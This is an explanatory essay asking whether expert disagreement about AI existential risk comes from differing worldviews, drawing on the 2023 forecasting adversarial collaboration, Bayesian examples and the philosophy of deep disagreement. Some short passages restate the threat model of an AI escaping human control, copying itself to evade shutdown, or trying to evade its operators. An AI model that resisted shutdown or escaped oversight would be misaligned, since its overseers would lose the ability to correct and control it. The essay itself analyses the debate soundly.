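# Whether disagreement about AI risk comes from deeper differences in worldview

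## What is being claimed, and what counts as a worldview

Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates ranging from effectively zero, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. One possible explanation is that researchers disagree less about AI than about how the world works: how quickly it changes, how far anyone can trust a theoretical argument about the future, and how well governments and companies respond to danger.

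Some people probably disagree for a simpler reason, which is that they have not heard the other side's arguments. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, the least worried were also the least familiar with concepts from AI safety research. But unfamiliarity does not explain every disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project in which 22 people debated the question for eight weeks. They formed two groups, the "skeptics", whose forecasts of the risk were low, and the "concerned", whose forecasts were high. The participants learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but the groups' median forecasts were still more than a hundredfold apart at the end.

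Lasting disagreement is odd in light of a theorem by Robert Aumann. He proved that ideally rational people must arrive at the same estimate if they start from the same prior (the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence) and have common knowledge of each other's estimates and rationality. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a philosophy paper that discusses the theorem, singles out the shared prior as a problematic assumption. Without it, two reasonable people can disagree indefinitely. The worldview explanation is in effect a theory of where different priors come from, though people may also disagree because they are not ideally rational.

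### The argument in dispute

In brief, the case for AI risk is that developers are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, and they are making progress. Nobody yet knows how to control such a system's goals, so they may differ from human ones. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. A capable system with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to escape human control, and people might die because they stood in its way or because it used up resources they need to survive. One concerned participant in the 2023 project said that the case "just isn't that hard to understand".

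The skeptics in that project mostly agreed that powerful AI would arrive this century, but they doubted other steps in the argument. Some thought that an AI would need advanced robotics before it could threaten everyone. Others pointed out that goals that call for human extinction are a small part of the enormous set of possible goals. Several expected people to notice the danger and act.

Much of the evidence on this dispute comes from forecasting research, which uses the terms "superforecaster" and "crux". A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question. For example, whether any AI system can copy itself and evade shutdown is a crux for someone who would become far more worried on learning that one can.

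A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability, or base rate. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who worked on the 2023 project, asked his interviewer to guess the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning is around one in 300,000, she revised her guess to one in 70,000, close to the true value of about one in 50,000. Nobody can look up a comparable figure for AI. Participants in the 2023 project proposed the Industrial Revolution, the Y2K scare and the extinctions that followed the arrival of *Homo sapiens* as precedents, and these suggest different levels of risk.

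### Two kinds of belief

An AI-specific belief is a belief about AI, such as that larger language models will become generally intelligent, that systems trained on human writing will absorb human values, or that developers would not notice a plan their AI had hidden well. A worldview is the set of beliefs and habits of judgment that a person applies to many subjects besides AI. It might include the belief that international coordination usually fails, or the habit of distrusting any forecast that no past case supports.

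Karger's favourite example is the disagreement about how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, which has nothing to do with computers. He told 80,000 Hours that people who think it came close might also be the people who worry about AI, because both opinions would reflect a belief that the world is fragile. This was a guess that he hoped to investigate.

Writers on the subject use the word more loosely than this. Field finds two "world views" among AI experts, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Opinions in the first cluster include that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly. A typical opinion in the second is that drives towards self-preservation will emerge spontaneously. These are all beliefs about AI specifically. The clusters may have deeper roots, but the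 survey could not detect them because all nine statements that respondents rated concerned AI or AI research.

### What a worldview might contain

The expected speed of change comes up most often. Rosenberg and colleagues describe skeptics as starting by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction by 2100 look unlikely even before they consider AI specifically. The concerned participants started from the history of humans, a more intelligent species, arriving on one continent after another as large mammals died out. Someone could hold both beliefs, thinking that most things change slowly but that the arrival of a superior intelligence is the exception.

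Trust in multi-step arguments is harder to characterize. Skeptics tended to picture extinction as the end of a long chain of events that must all happen, and to multiply the probabilities. If there are four events, each with even odds given the ones before, the product is about 6%. A concerned participant who appears under the pseudonym Teshi observed that the concerned camp reasons the same way about survival. Several things must go right for humanity to survive, and if there are four of them with the same odds, the chance of survival is about 6% and the chance of catastrophe about 94%. Teshi called the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure". The groups disagree about which outcome needs explaining. Both accepted the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but skeptics considered it extraordinary to claim that AI will kill everyone, while the concerned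 group considered it extraordinary to claim that humanity would go on living safely beside something smarter than itself.

The skeptics also gave little weight to any theoretical argument that observation had not yet confirmed, and preferred to reason from the base rates of similar past events. The concerned group thought that base rates are a poor guide to an unprecedented event.

Worldview also includes confidence in institutions and in human response generally. Karger's examples include whether people can coordinate on complex problems and whether regulation has the effects that lawmakers expect. The summary in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that skeptics generally see the world as more resilient to catastrophic risks. A person may believe this without trusting governments, for example because they think eight billion people spread over six continents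 would be very hard to wipe out.

Attitude to technological progress overlaps with all of this. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analyses an interview in which LeCun argues that technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures, in a continuing game of cat and mouse. That is an expectation about technology in general. It differs from enthusiasm for technology, since a person can love technology and still expect a particular invention to go badly.

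Values are the weakest candidate for the deeper difference behind disagreement about AI risk. Koçak and colleagues note that researchers often attribute public disputes about risk to moral values. To look for signs of this, they used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the root disagreements were over causes and forecasts, and about 11% were over values. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, but the result makes sense because how terrible extinction would be has no bearing on how likely it is, except through wishful or fearful thinking. A participant in the 2023 project remarked that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity and a 25% chance are both "too damn high" and call for the same policy.

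### Where the line blurs

The remark that technology spreads slowly sounds like a worldview, and Rosenberg and colleagues cite it as evidence of one that reaches beyond AI. They also list it among the skeptics' reasons for expecting AI itself to develop slowly. The same two comments appear in both places. A skeptic called Ash wrote that people take longer than expected to adopt a new kind of product, and another, Blake, wrote that old technology tends to stay in use longer than predicted.

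Both placements are defensible. Applying a general rule to AI requires a second premise, that AI is the kind of thing the rule covers, and that premise is an AI-specific belief. Two people can agree about how slowly electricity or the telephone spread and still disagree about whether software that helps to install itself will follow the same path. LeCun and Yampolskiy seem to disagree in this way. Yampolskiy responds to the history of countermeasures by arguing that an existential risk allows no second chance, which he can do without denying the history. Koçak and colleagues therefore trace the dispute partly to whether the historical pattern applies to risks from which there is no recovery.

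The claim that people respond to danger once they see it can likewise be general or specific to AI. Applied to governments and publics in general, it expresses confidence in human response. One participant's version, that dangers "will be apparent before they reach critical levels", depends on whether AI systems give early warning, which someone with great faith in governments might well doubt.

Even trust in multi-step arguments may be less general than it looks. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2023 project, posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected to calling this trust a difference in worldview without knowing whether the concerned group reasons the same way about most questions. If they do so only about AI, it could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another reader offered a more innocent explanation, that someone who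 predicts a break with precedent needs a theory of why the future will differ from the past, while someone who predicts continuity can point to the record. The concerned group could then make long arguments because their position requires them, without having any special taste for theory.

### Three claims under one name

"They disagree because of worldview" can mean at least three things.

The first, which may be called the direct claim, is that worldview changes a person's estimate of AI risk without first changing their other beliefs about AI. Blake comes close to illustrating it. In a call with a concerned participant, Blake objected to the whole train of logic rather than the individual points, because "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". A person who reasons like this can give each premise about AI some weight and still mostly reject the conclusion, because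 they think conclusions reached this way have a poor record.

According to the filter claim, worldview acts earlier, by determining which arguments about AI a person finds strong. Someone who thinks technology spreads slowly hears about a new model and still expects dangerous systems to be a long way off. Someone who discounts theory hears the argument for instrumental convergence and concludes that it shows the danger is possible but not that it is likely. By the time such people state a probability, their different AI-specific beliefs fully account for the gap between their estimates, but their worldviews led them to those beliefs.

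The leftover claim is much weaker. An investigator lists the disagreements about AI, finds that they do not account for the whole gap, and calls the rest worldview. This explains nothing, since the rest could equally come from AI-specific beliefs that nobody asked about, loyalty to colleagues, or differences of temperament. Rosenberg and colleagues say they do not know why their two groups differ on the larger questions, and they mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons.

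A single belief about AI might also produce what looks like a pessimistic worldview. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, people who rated one existential risk high tended to rate the others high too. Karger told 80,000 Hours that this may reflect a general belief that the world is fragile, or that some people are too gloomy and others too cheerful. He also pointed out that someone who expects AI to make engineered pandemics and nuclear war more likely will give high figures for all three.

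Which of these is true determines whether we should expect more evidence about AI to settle the dispute. Koçak and colleagues argue that accumulating evidence can reduce disagreements over forecasts and research can reduce disagreements over causes, while conflicts over definitions and values call for translation or negotiation. If the gap consists of ordinary AI-specific beliefs, better measurements of AI systems should narrow it. If the direct claim is true, those measurements will help much less, and the two sides would have to argue instead about the track record of theory or the pace of history. The leftover claim is compatible with either outcome.

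Under the filter claim, new facts about AI would still matter, but each side would give weight to different ones. Most skeptics in the 2023 project were unmoved by theoretical arguments and said they would revise their forecasts after real-world demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group tended to be about alignment, the research that tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend.

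## What would have to be observed to separate the two

Two people, Dana and Paul, might both put the chance that AI poses a high risk at 10%, then hear the same persuasive, multi-step argument that the risk is high. How much the argument should change their estimates depends on how often people come up with similar arguments for false conclusions.

Suppose multi-step arguments are generally reliable. Then the probability that someone has found a persuasive one for high risk is 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low. If such arguments are unreliable, because clever people can build one for almost anything, the probability is 0.5 either way, and the argument's existence is no evidence about the risk. Dana is 80% sure that such arguments are reliable, while Paul is only 10% sure.

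Neither knows which supposition is true, so each must average over both. For Dana, the probability of hearing a persuasive argument is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 if the risk is high, and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 if it is low. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours high risk. She then uses Bayes' theorem to update her starting odds of 1 to 9, multiplying them by that ratio. Paul does the same with his own figures.

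| | Dana | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that multi-step arguments are reliable | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of a persuasive argument if risk is high | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Chance of a persuasive argument if risk is low | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Estimate of high risk after one argument | 34% | 12% |
| Estimate after a second, independent argument | 57% | 13% |

Dana and Paul agree on every fact about AI. They may expect human-level systems in the same year and have the same opinion of every safety technique. They disagree only about arguments in general, and this makes Dana's estimate almost three times Paul's. A second argument of the same kind widens the gap between their estimates, so exchanging more theory would not settle their disagreement.

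The numbers are invented. They show that a general belief could produce a large disagreement about AI, but we would need evidence about real people to know whether one does.

### Three tests

The cross-domain test checks whether people who differ about AI differ in the same way on questions unrelated to AI. If a difference in worldview explains Dana and Paul's disagreement, a long argument that a new kind of mortgage will make banks fail should again change Dana's view more than Paul's. If she trusts long arguments only when they concern AI, her trust is too narrow to count as a worldview, and it may be the special pleading that one reader of the 2023 project suspected.

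An investigator can miss a real difference by asking the wrong questions. Dana might trust long arguments in engineering but not in economics, and the mortgage example would then make her look like Paul. It is at least as easy to find a difference that isn't real. If someone tries twenty unrelated questions, each with a 5% chance of showing a spurious difference, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. The investigator therefore has to say beforehand which questions should divide people, and in which direction. Some people also give high probabilities to anything unfamiliar, so they will seem worried about AI, asteroids and supervolcanoes alike. Asking about welcome surprises would identify them, since a person who thinks the world is fragile has no reason to give high odds to a cure for dementia.

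The shared-evidence test checks whether people with different worldviews respond differently to the same new fact or argument about AI. It works well on Dana and Paul, who start with the same estimate and end 22 points apart. Real disputants rarely start with the same estimate, so comparing their changes in percentage points can mislead. If someone at 25% and someone at 0.1% both consider a new finding three times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low, the first rises 25 points to 50%, while the second rises a fifth of a point to about 0.3%, though they judged the finding identically. A fair comparison has to use odds, which tripled for both. It also has to use evidence that is new to everyone, because a person who heard the argument years ago has already included it in their estimate.

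Even a genuine difference in how people respond to evidence does not have to come from a difference in worldview. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, describe two spectators, Alice and Bob, who see that white is ahead in an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is. Their background beliefs differ, but only about who is playing which color. With AI, the equivalent might be a disagreement about whether a particular company reports its safety tests honestly. To attribute different responses to worldview, an investigator would need to have measured people's worldviews beforehand and shown that they predict who changes their mind.

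The held-fixed test checks whether worldview still predicts risk estimates among people with the same AI-specific beliefs. Its result depends on which beliefs the investigator holds fixed. If the questionnaire covers only timelines and technical facts, Dana and Paul give the same answers but their risk estimates still differ, and the investigator correctly attributes the difference to their worldviews. If it also asks "How strong is the argument that AI is dangerous?", Dana says the argument favours high risk by 4.6 to 1 and Paul says 1.2 to 1. Any two people who start at 10% and give the same answer to this question will have the same final estimate, whatever they think of theory. Worldview will therefore seem to predict nothing, even though it caused the entire disagreement in this example.

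The judgment of how strong the argument is is what statisticians call a mediator, something through which one thing affects another. Holding a mediator fixed removes the influence that passes through it. Dana and Paul also show how little separates the direct claim from the filter claim. Their worldviews appear to act through an AI-specific belief if the questionnaire includes a question about the argument's strength, and directly if it doesn't.

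Leaving out too much causes the reverse mistake. Suppose that worldview has no influence and that estimates depend only on timelines, so that people who expect human-level AI soon put the risk at 30% and everyone else puts it at 5%. Suppose also that 70% of those who trust theory expect it soon, against 30% of those who distrust theory, because more of the first group happen to be programmers who work with AI every day. The average estimates are then 22.5% and 12.5%. An investigator who never asked about timelines would attribute the ten-point gap to trust in theory.

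Holding timelines fixed makes the ten-point difference disappear. This is the right result for the programmers, but it would be the wrong one if people expected AI soon because they trusted a theoretical argument for it. The survey figures would be the same in both cases, so a single survey cannot show whether a belief about AI comes from a person's worldview and then affects their estimate, or is an independent cause of the estimate. To distinguish the two, an investigator has to find out where the belief came from.

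### Which way the influence runs

Dana's trust in theory came first and her estimate followed. But an estimate of the risk can also change a person's worldview, and to a small extent it does so even in her case. Both she and Paul thought high risk unlikely, so a persuasive argument for it is some evidence that people can argue persuasively for anything. By the same arithmetic, hearing one lowers her confidence in multi-step arguments from 80% to 59%, and his from 10% to 4%. If they later learned for certain that the risk was high, hers would rise to 88% and his to 17%. Similarly, a researcher who becomes convinced that AI companies are behaving recklessly might lose faith in institutions of every kind. In a survey, that distrust would look like the cause of the researcher's worry about AI.

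It would help to survey people about their worldview before they have thought much about AI, then track both their worldview and their estimates of AI risk for several years. If their initial worldview predicts later changes in their risk estimates, but their early risk estimates do not predict later changes in worldview, then worldview is probably influencing the estimates. This would not be proof, since some earlier factor may have influenced both.

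Changing one belief and measuring the other would give better evidence. Suppose that before they hear the argument about AI, Dana and Paul look up ten old disputes that events have since settled. In nine of them, the presence or absence of a persuasive multi-step argument matched the truth. If such arguments are reliable, the chance of this result is about 39%, and if they are worthless it is about 1%. Paul's confidence in them should rise from 10% to 82%. After he hears the argument about AI, his AI estimate will then be 35% instead of 12%, though he has learned nothing more about AI. Dana's will be 49%, so the gap between them will be smaller. If real people read a record like this, come to trust theory more, and leave their AI estimates where they were, then those estimates don't depend on their trust in theory. The opposite experiment would be to show people a new AI capability and check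 whether their answers about nuclear war or financial regulation change.

A community or profession might also shape both beliefs. Someone who joins a forecasting club learns to start from base rates and absorbs the club's opinion of AI along the way, while someone who joins an AI safety reading group learns to take long arguments seriously and absorbs a different opinion. The habit of mind doesn't cause the opinion in either case, so changing one would not change the other.

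Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for each group, one highly informative crux was whether its own members would change their estimates of AI risk over time. This could be conformity. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treat their peers as a source of information, and would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that something surprising had come to light. Their study could not separate these two explanations. Following people from before they join a community would help, and so would studying a popular course on AI risk that admitted applicants by lottery, since chance alone would then decide which applicants were exposed to the group.

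Finally, a correlation can arise from the way people enter a sample. Imagine a population in which half the people trust theory, half worry about AI, and the two traits are unrelated. One club attracts only people with both traits, and another attracts only people with neither. A study that recruits from the two clubs will find a perfect correlation that does not exist in the wider population. Selection can also create a negative correlation. If an online forum attracts only people with at least one of the traits, everyone there who doesn't trust theory will worry about AI, but only half of those who trust theory will. To rule out these effects, a study would have to take a random sample from a population that was not selected for either trait and check whether the correlation remains. The 2023 project could not do this because it recruited people for their opposing forecasts.

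These arrangements can coexist. A person who already likes theory may seek out a community that rewards it, worry more about AI as a result, and then trust theory more. An estimate of how much of the disagreement comes from worldview would have to separate the effects of causes that reinforce each other. Studies that follow people over time could at least show which of these changes first.

### Measuring a worldview

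The tests can't separate the two explanations if the worldview questionnaire mentions AI. The two "world views" that Field describes correlate strongly with beliefs about how controllable AI systems are. But those world views are opinions about AI, so the correlation shows only that people's beliefs about AI are consistent with one another.

A usable scale for measuring worldview would leave out AI, as the cultural-values scales in surveys of the public do. It would include questions about how quickly electricity or the telephone spread, how close the Cold War came to nuclear war, or how well long arguments have held up in other fields. Questions about the past are better than questions about the future, because someone who expects AI to transform the century will carry that expectation into forecasts of economic growth, pandemics and war.

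Transcripts are a poor substitute for a measurement scale. Koçak and colleagues say that they analyse only the reasons people express, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion, and make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. A debater who cites the slow spread of past technologies may have based an opinion of AI on that history, or may have formed the opinion first and then looked for history to support it.

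Measuring AI-specific beliefs carelessly misleads an investigator nearly as much as leaving them out. In the earlier example, people's risk estimates depend only on their timelines. If one in five of them ticks the wrong box when asked about timelines, then among those who say they expect AI soon, about 90% of the people who trust theory actually do, compared with 63% of the people who distrust it. The two groups' average estimates are roughly 28% and 21%. An investigator who holds reported timelines fixed would therefore find a seven-point effect of worldview, even though worldview has no effect once actual timelines are held fixed.

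Drawing distinctions like these also requires far more people than an intensive debate can include. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. If a study of 22 people finds a correlation of 0.4 between worldview and AI risk estimates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.70, so the result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. Estimating the correlation to within 0.1 would take about 270 people.

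The held-fixed test needs an even larger sample, because it compares people only with others who share their AI-specific beliefs. Sorting 22 people by three yes-or-no beliefs produces eight groups, with fewer than three people in each on average. Fitting a statistical model avoids this sorting but requires assuming that each belief has much the same effect on everyone. If Dana and Paul are realistic, that assumption is false, because the same argument affects them very differently.

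### Doubts about separating them at all

With enough money, researchers could overcome all these obstacles. But there are philosophical reasons to suspect that even perfect data could not separate worldview from beliefs about AI.

To hold beliefs about AI fixed, an investigator has to assume that some facts about AI mean the same thing to everyone. Jern and colleagues show that this may not be true. They draw each situation as a network of arrows from causes to effects, with a hypothesis, some data and one further factor. If the further factor influences the data only through the hypothesis, two people who agree on how the parts are connected can never move in opposite directions after seeing the same data. If it influences the data in some other way, they can. Dana and Paul fit the second kind of network, with the reliability of arguments as the further factor, although they happen to move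 in the same direction. A third person might believe that real dangers can be plainly observed, so that people build long theories mainly where there is nothing to observe. If this person puts the chance of a persuasive argument at 0.3 when the risk is high and 0.5 when it is low, hearing one should lower their estimate of the chance that the risk is high from 10% to about 6%.

In one of Jern and colleagues' examples, the further factor is explicitly a worldview. In a 1975 experiment, committed Christians and less religious people read a story in which church leaders covered up evidence against the divinity of Jesus. Afterwards, the believers were more certain of their faith and the others were less certain. Jern and colleagues suggest that a Christian worldview might include both the belief that Jesus is the son of God and the expectation that the world will challenge his followers. With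 the probabilities they chose for illustration, the believer can go from 82% to 87% and the doubter from 18% to 14% without either making a mistake.

In a study of nuclear power, supporters and opponents read the same description of a real breakdown that operators had contained, and each side became more confident in its view. One explanation is that a contained breakdown reassures people who expect breakdowns and judge a plant by how it copes with them, but alarms people who regard any breakdown as dangerous. An AI system that tried to evade its operators and failed would invite the same two reactions.

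Jern and colleagues claim only that the original studies cannot rule these accounts out. Their own experiment gave the accounts qualified support. They told 417 people how common each of four fictional diseases was, with the diseases grouped into two classes, and then showed them two contradictory test results for a patient. In one version, it made sense to dismiss the result that pointed to a rare disease and grow more confident in the first diagnosis. Of the participants who also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% grew more confident, compared with 22% in a control group. Among those who were not asked about accuracy, the most common response was to grow less confident, even though it still made sense to grow more confident.

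This work is less discouraging for the three tests than it first appears, because the two people in each network agree on how everything is connected and differ only over the starting probability of some factor. An investigator can ask about that factor separately, and evidence on it can accumulate. *Rational Irrationality*, a study of beliefs about climate change, fits the same kind of network to experimental data to help identify why people's views diverge. Doing the same for AI risk would require finding the belief that makes the same fact look different to different people, and would not require a neutral fact about AI.

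There is also a limit to how much differences in background beliefs can explain. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person cannot rationally polarize in a predictable direction, whatever their background beliefs. If Dana expected to become more worried, for example, she should already be more worried. Before anyone speaks, she has about a 24% chance of hearing a persuasive argument, which would raise her estimate to 34%, and a 76% chance of hearing none, which would lower it to about 2%. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average about 10%, which is her starting estimate.

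In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst observes that people sort themselves into ideological groups and that their beliefs then often change in predictable ways. He argues for relaxing the standard Bayesian assumptions rather than concluding that people are irrational. This suggests a simple additional check for the dispute about AI, which is to ask people who are about to join an AI safety group or a forecasting team what they expect to think in a year. If they can foresee the direction of their own change, a different worldview combined with ordinary Bayesian reasoning will not account for it, and the group's influence becomes a more likely explanation.

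The philosophy of disagreement gives a second reason for doubt. Elga (2007) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that when you disagree with someone you had considered as likely to be right as you, you should still consider them as likely to be right. To apply this rule, you must judge their reliability while setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed question. That is easy with a multiplication problem, because you can go by their record on other arithmetic problems.

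Judging the other person independently of the dispute is much harder for Elga's characters Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions they have discussed, such as whether people have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. If Ann sets aside only abortion, she still has reasons to distrust Beth. If she sets aside all the related questions too, Elga says, there is no fact of the matter about what she thinks of Beth, because she has set aside too much of her outlook. He compares this to asking what you think of Jennifer Lopez, which you can answer while ignoring what you read in the tabloids but not while ignoring your belief that the Earth exists.

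Someone who has worked on AI risk for ten years may be in Ann's position, because their opinions about technological progress, governments and the value of theory all developed while they were thinking about AI. Asking what their worldview would be with AI set aside may be like asking about Lopez without the Earth, though a questionnaire would still produce a score.

Elga's argument, though, is about what one person can conclude about another, so it applies only partly to research that compares many people. He also distinguishes what a person would believe with some of their reasoning set aside from what they actually believed before doing that reasoning. People who have not yet encountered the case for AI risk still hold the second kind of belief, and an investigator can ask them about it. This is a strong reason to test newcomers, even if veterans would give more interesting answers.

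Elga also accepts that when two people share most of an outlook and differ only on a few connected questions, they can assess each other and should move toward each other's views. The two groups in the 2023 project may be closer to this case than to that of Ann and Beth. They agreed that powerful AI was coming this century, and both were willing to state their opinions as probabilities of defined events.

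Fogelin (2005; first published 1985) goes further than Elga in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*. He argues that people can argue with each other only if they share background beliefs and ways of settling questions. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can check the record book. In a deep disagreement, the parties' underlying principles clash, so they have nothing comparable to consult. They may still disagree even if they are unbiased, consistent and rigorous and agree on every relevant fact. Fogelin thinks no rational procedure can resolve such a dispute and only persuasion remains.

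Whether to trust theory where no past case exists looks like a question of this kind. Dana and Paul could settle it with their ten old disputes only if they agreed on which ten to use. Dana might want to include the physicists who foresaw the nuclear chain reaction, and Paul the writers who predicted mass famine in the 1970s. If each rejects the other's list because they disagree about how far to trust theory, the old disputes can't settle the question.

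In other respects, the dispute about AI does not fit Fogelin's description well. His main examples, abortion and affirmative action, depend on who has moral standing, and he says that deep disagreements are immune to appeals to facts. But most of the skeptics in the 2023 project said which demonstrations would change their minds. Events will also eventually settle a forecast, as they will never settle the moral status of a fetus, although nobody would be left to concede if humanity went extinct. Fogelin himself cautions that deep disagreements need not be common, and that a dispute may be impossible to resolve merely because one side is stubborn.

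Other philosophers have questioned whether deep disagreements are as hopeless as Fogelin suggests. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Richard Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that they can be rationally resolved. Henderson (2020) takes up the part of the debate that concerns consensus and the suspension of judgment. If two people can resolve a dispute by both suspending judgment, resolution is easier to reach than Fogelin implies. Suspending judgment helps less with a forecast, because a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs some figure, and no obvious number amounts to having no opinion. Godden, in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, discusses cases in which he thinks reason helps resolve a deep disagreement.

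Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, accepts that some disputes cannot be resolved rationally but rejects Fogelin's view that they must involve whole systems of belief. A single proposition can be enough. This is encouraging for separating the two, since an investigator can isolate one proposition far more easily than a way of life. Dana and Paul differ over exactly one proposition, so their disagreement would be easy to locate even if it proved impossible to resolve.

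Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how the parties could tell that their disagreement is deep. A long debate without convergence is weak evidence, because the same thing would happen if the decisive facts had not arrived yet. The two explanations differ in what they predict once those facts arrive. People who agree on how to settle the question will eventually check the facts and change their views. If both sides had agreed beforehand that a particular result would count, saw that result, and then each found a principled reason to discount it, Fogelin's diagnosis of deep disagreement would begin to look right.

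## What the 2023 adversarial collaboration tested and found

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked people on both sides of the dispute over AI risk to say in advance which results would change their minds. The year before, AI experts and superforecasters had argued about this risk in a forecasting tournament and had hardly changed each other's minds. Some readers suspected that many superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk, or that the tournament lacked experts who could make it well. Rosenberg and colleagues made the new project smaller and more intensive to test whether the disagreement would persist.

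The eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended or approved the concerned participants.

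The project defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse, starting before 2100, in which for at least a million years the world's yearly output stays below $1 trillion or its population stays below one million. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of the funder's researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022.

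Participants worked for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics began with a reading list on AI risk. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a call with an opponent, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and set aside about an hour for each of four questions.

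The figures below come from the 2024 report, which is more than a hundred pages long. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), a 17-page peer-reviewed version by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, appeared in the December issue of *Risk Analysis*. It has two new authors, Harrison Durland and Otto Kuusela. The title no longer mentions the roots of disagreement, and the subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration instead of its "potential and pitfalls". This change of emphasis is fair, given how little the forecasts moved.

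### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but little of this was due to the debate. The concerned group's median fell by five points. The same person gave the median forecast at the start and at the end, so the fall reflects only that person's revision. That person attributed the change to people reacting more seriously to AI risk in recent months than expected. GPT-4 had just become available, and regulators and the public were beginning to respond.

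Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three cited the reaction of policymakers or the public, including the one whose forecast fell most, from 60% to 30%. Another had found that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species extinct was less bleak than they had thought. Only one credited the project's discussions, which had led them to put more weight on AI taking over without killing everyone. The last gave no reason.

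Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. One skeptic raised their forecast after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction followed much later, then partly reversed the increase after working out that an economy small enough to meet the definition would mean at least 85% of people had died. Another raised theirs after discussing instrumental convergence, then lowered it below its starting point because they expected regulation to stall open-source AI. News of regulation lowered forecasts on both sides.

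One skeptic had put the risk at one in a hundred million. On a call, they remarked that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They then realised that the forecast must already be too low, since a forecast should take into account any change the forecaster expects to make, and multiplied it by ten. Later they multiplied it by ten again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

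Small shifts like these are common when opponents collaborate. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Participants in the AI project also had few new facts to consider, since almost all the events they were asked about were years away.

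The two groups also disagreed about a milder definition of disaster. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the median estimate was 32% among the concerned participants and 1% among the skeptics.

### Whether the groups misunderstood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap between the groups: they did not understand each other, they disagreed about what to expect of AI by 2030, they disagreed about what to expect in the longer run, or they had different worldviews.

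To check for misunderstanding, the researchers asked all participants at the end to give the three best arguments on each side. Each group's account of the other's arguments matched the other's own account well. The concerned participants named the skeptics' points about long chains of events and untested theory, and their view that killing everyone is hard. The skeptics correctly reported the concerned group's view that alignment is a hard technical problem, that AI has progressed quickly, and that competition discourages caution. Blake, a skeptic, even complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" when presenting the concerned side's case. The main mismatch was that skeptics often credited the concerned group with arguing that even an unlikely danger deserves great care if it is bad enough, an argument the concerned participants used much less.

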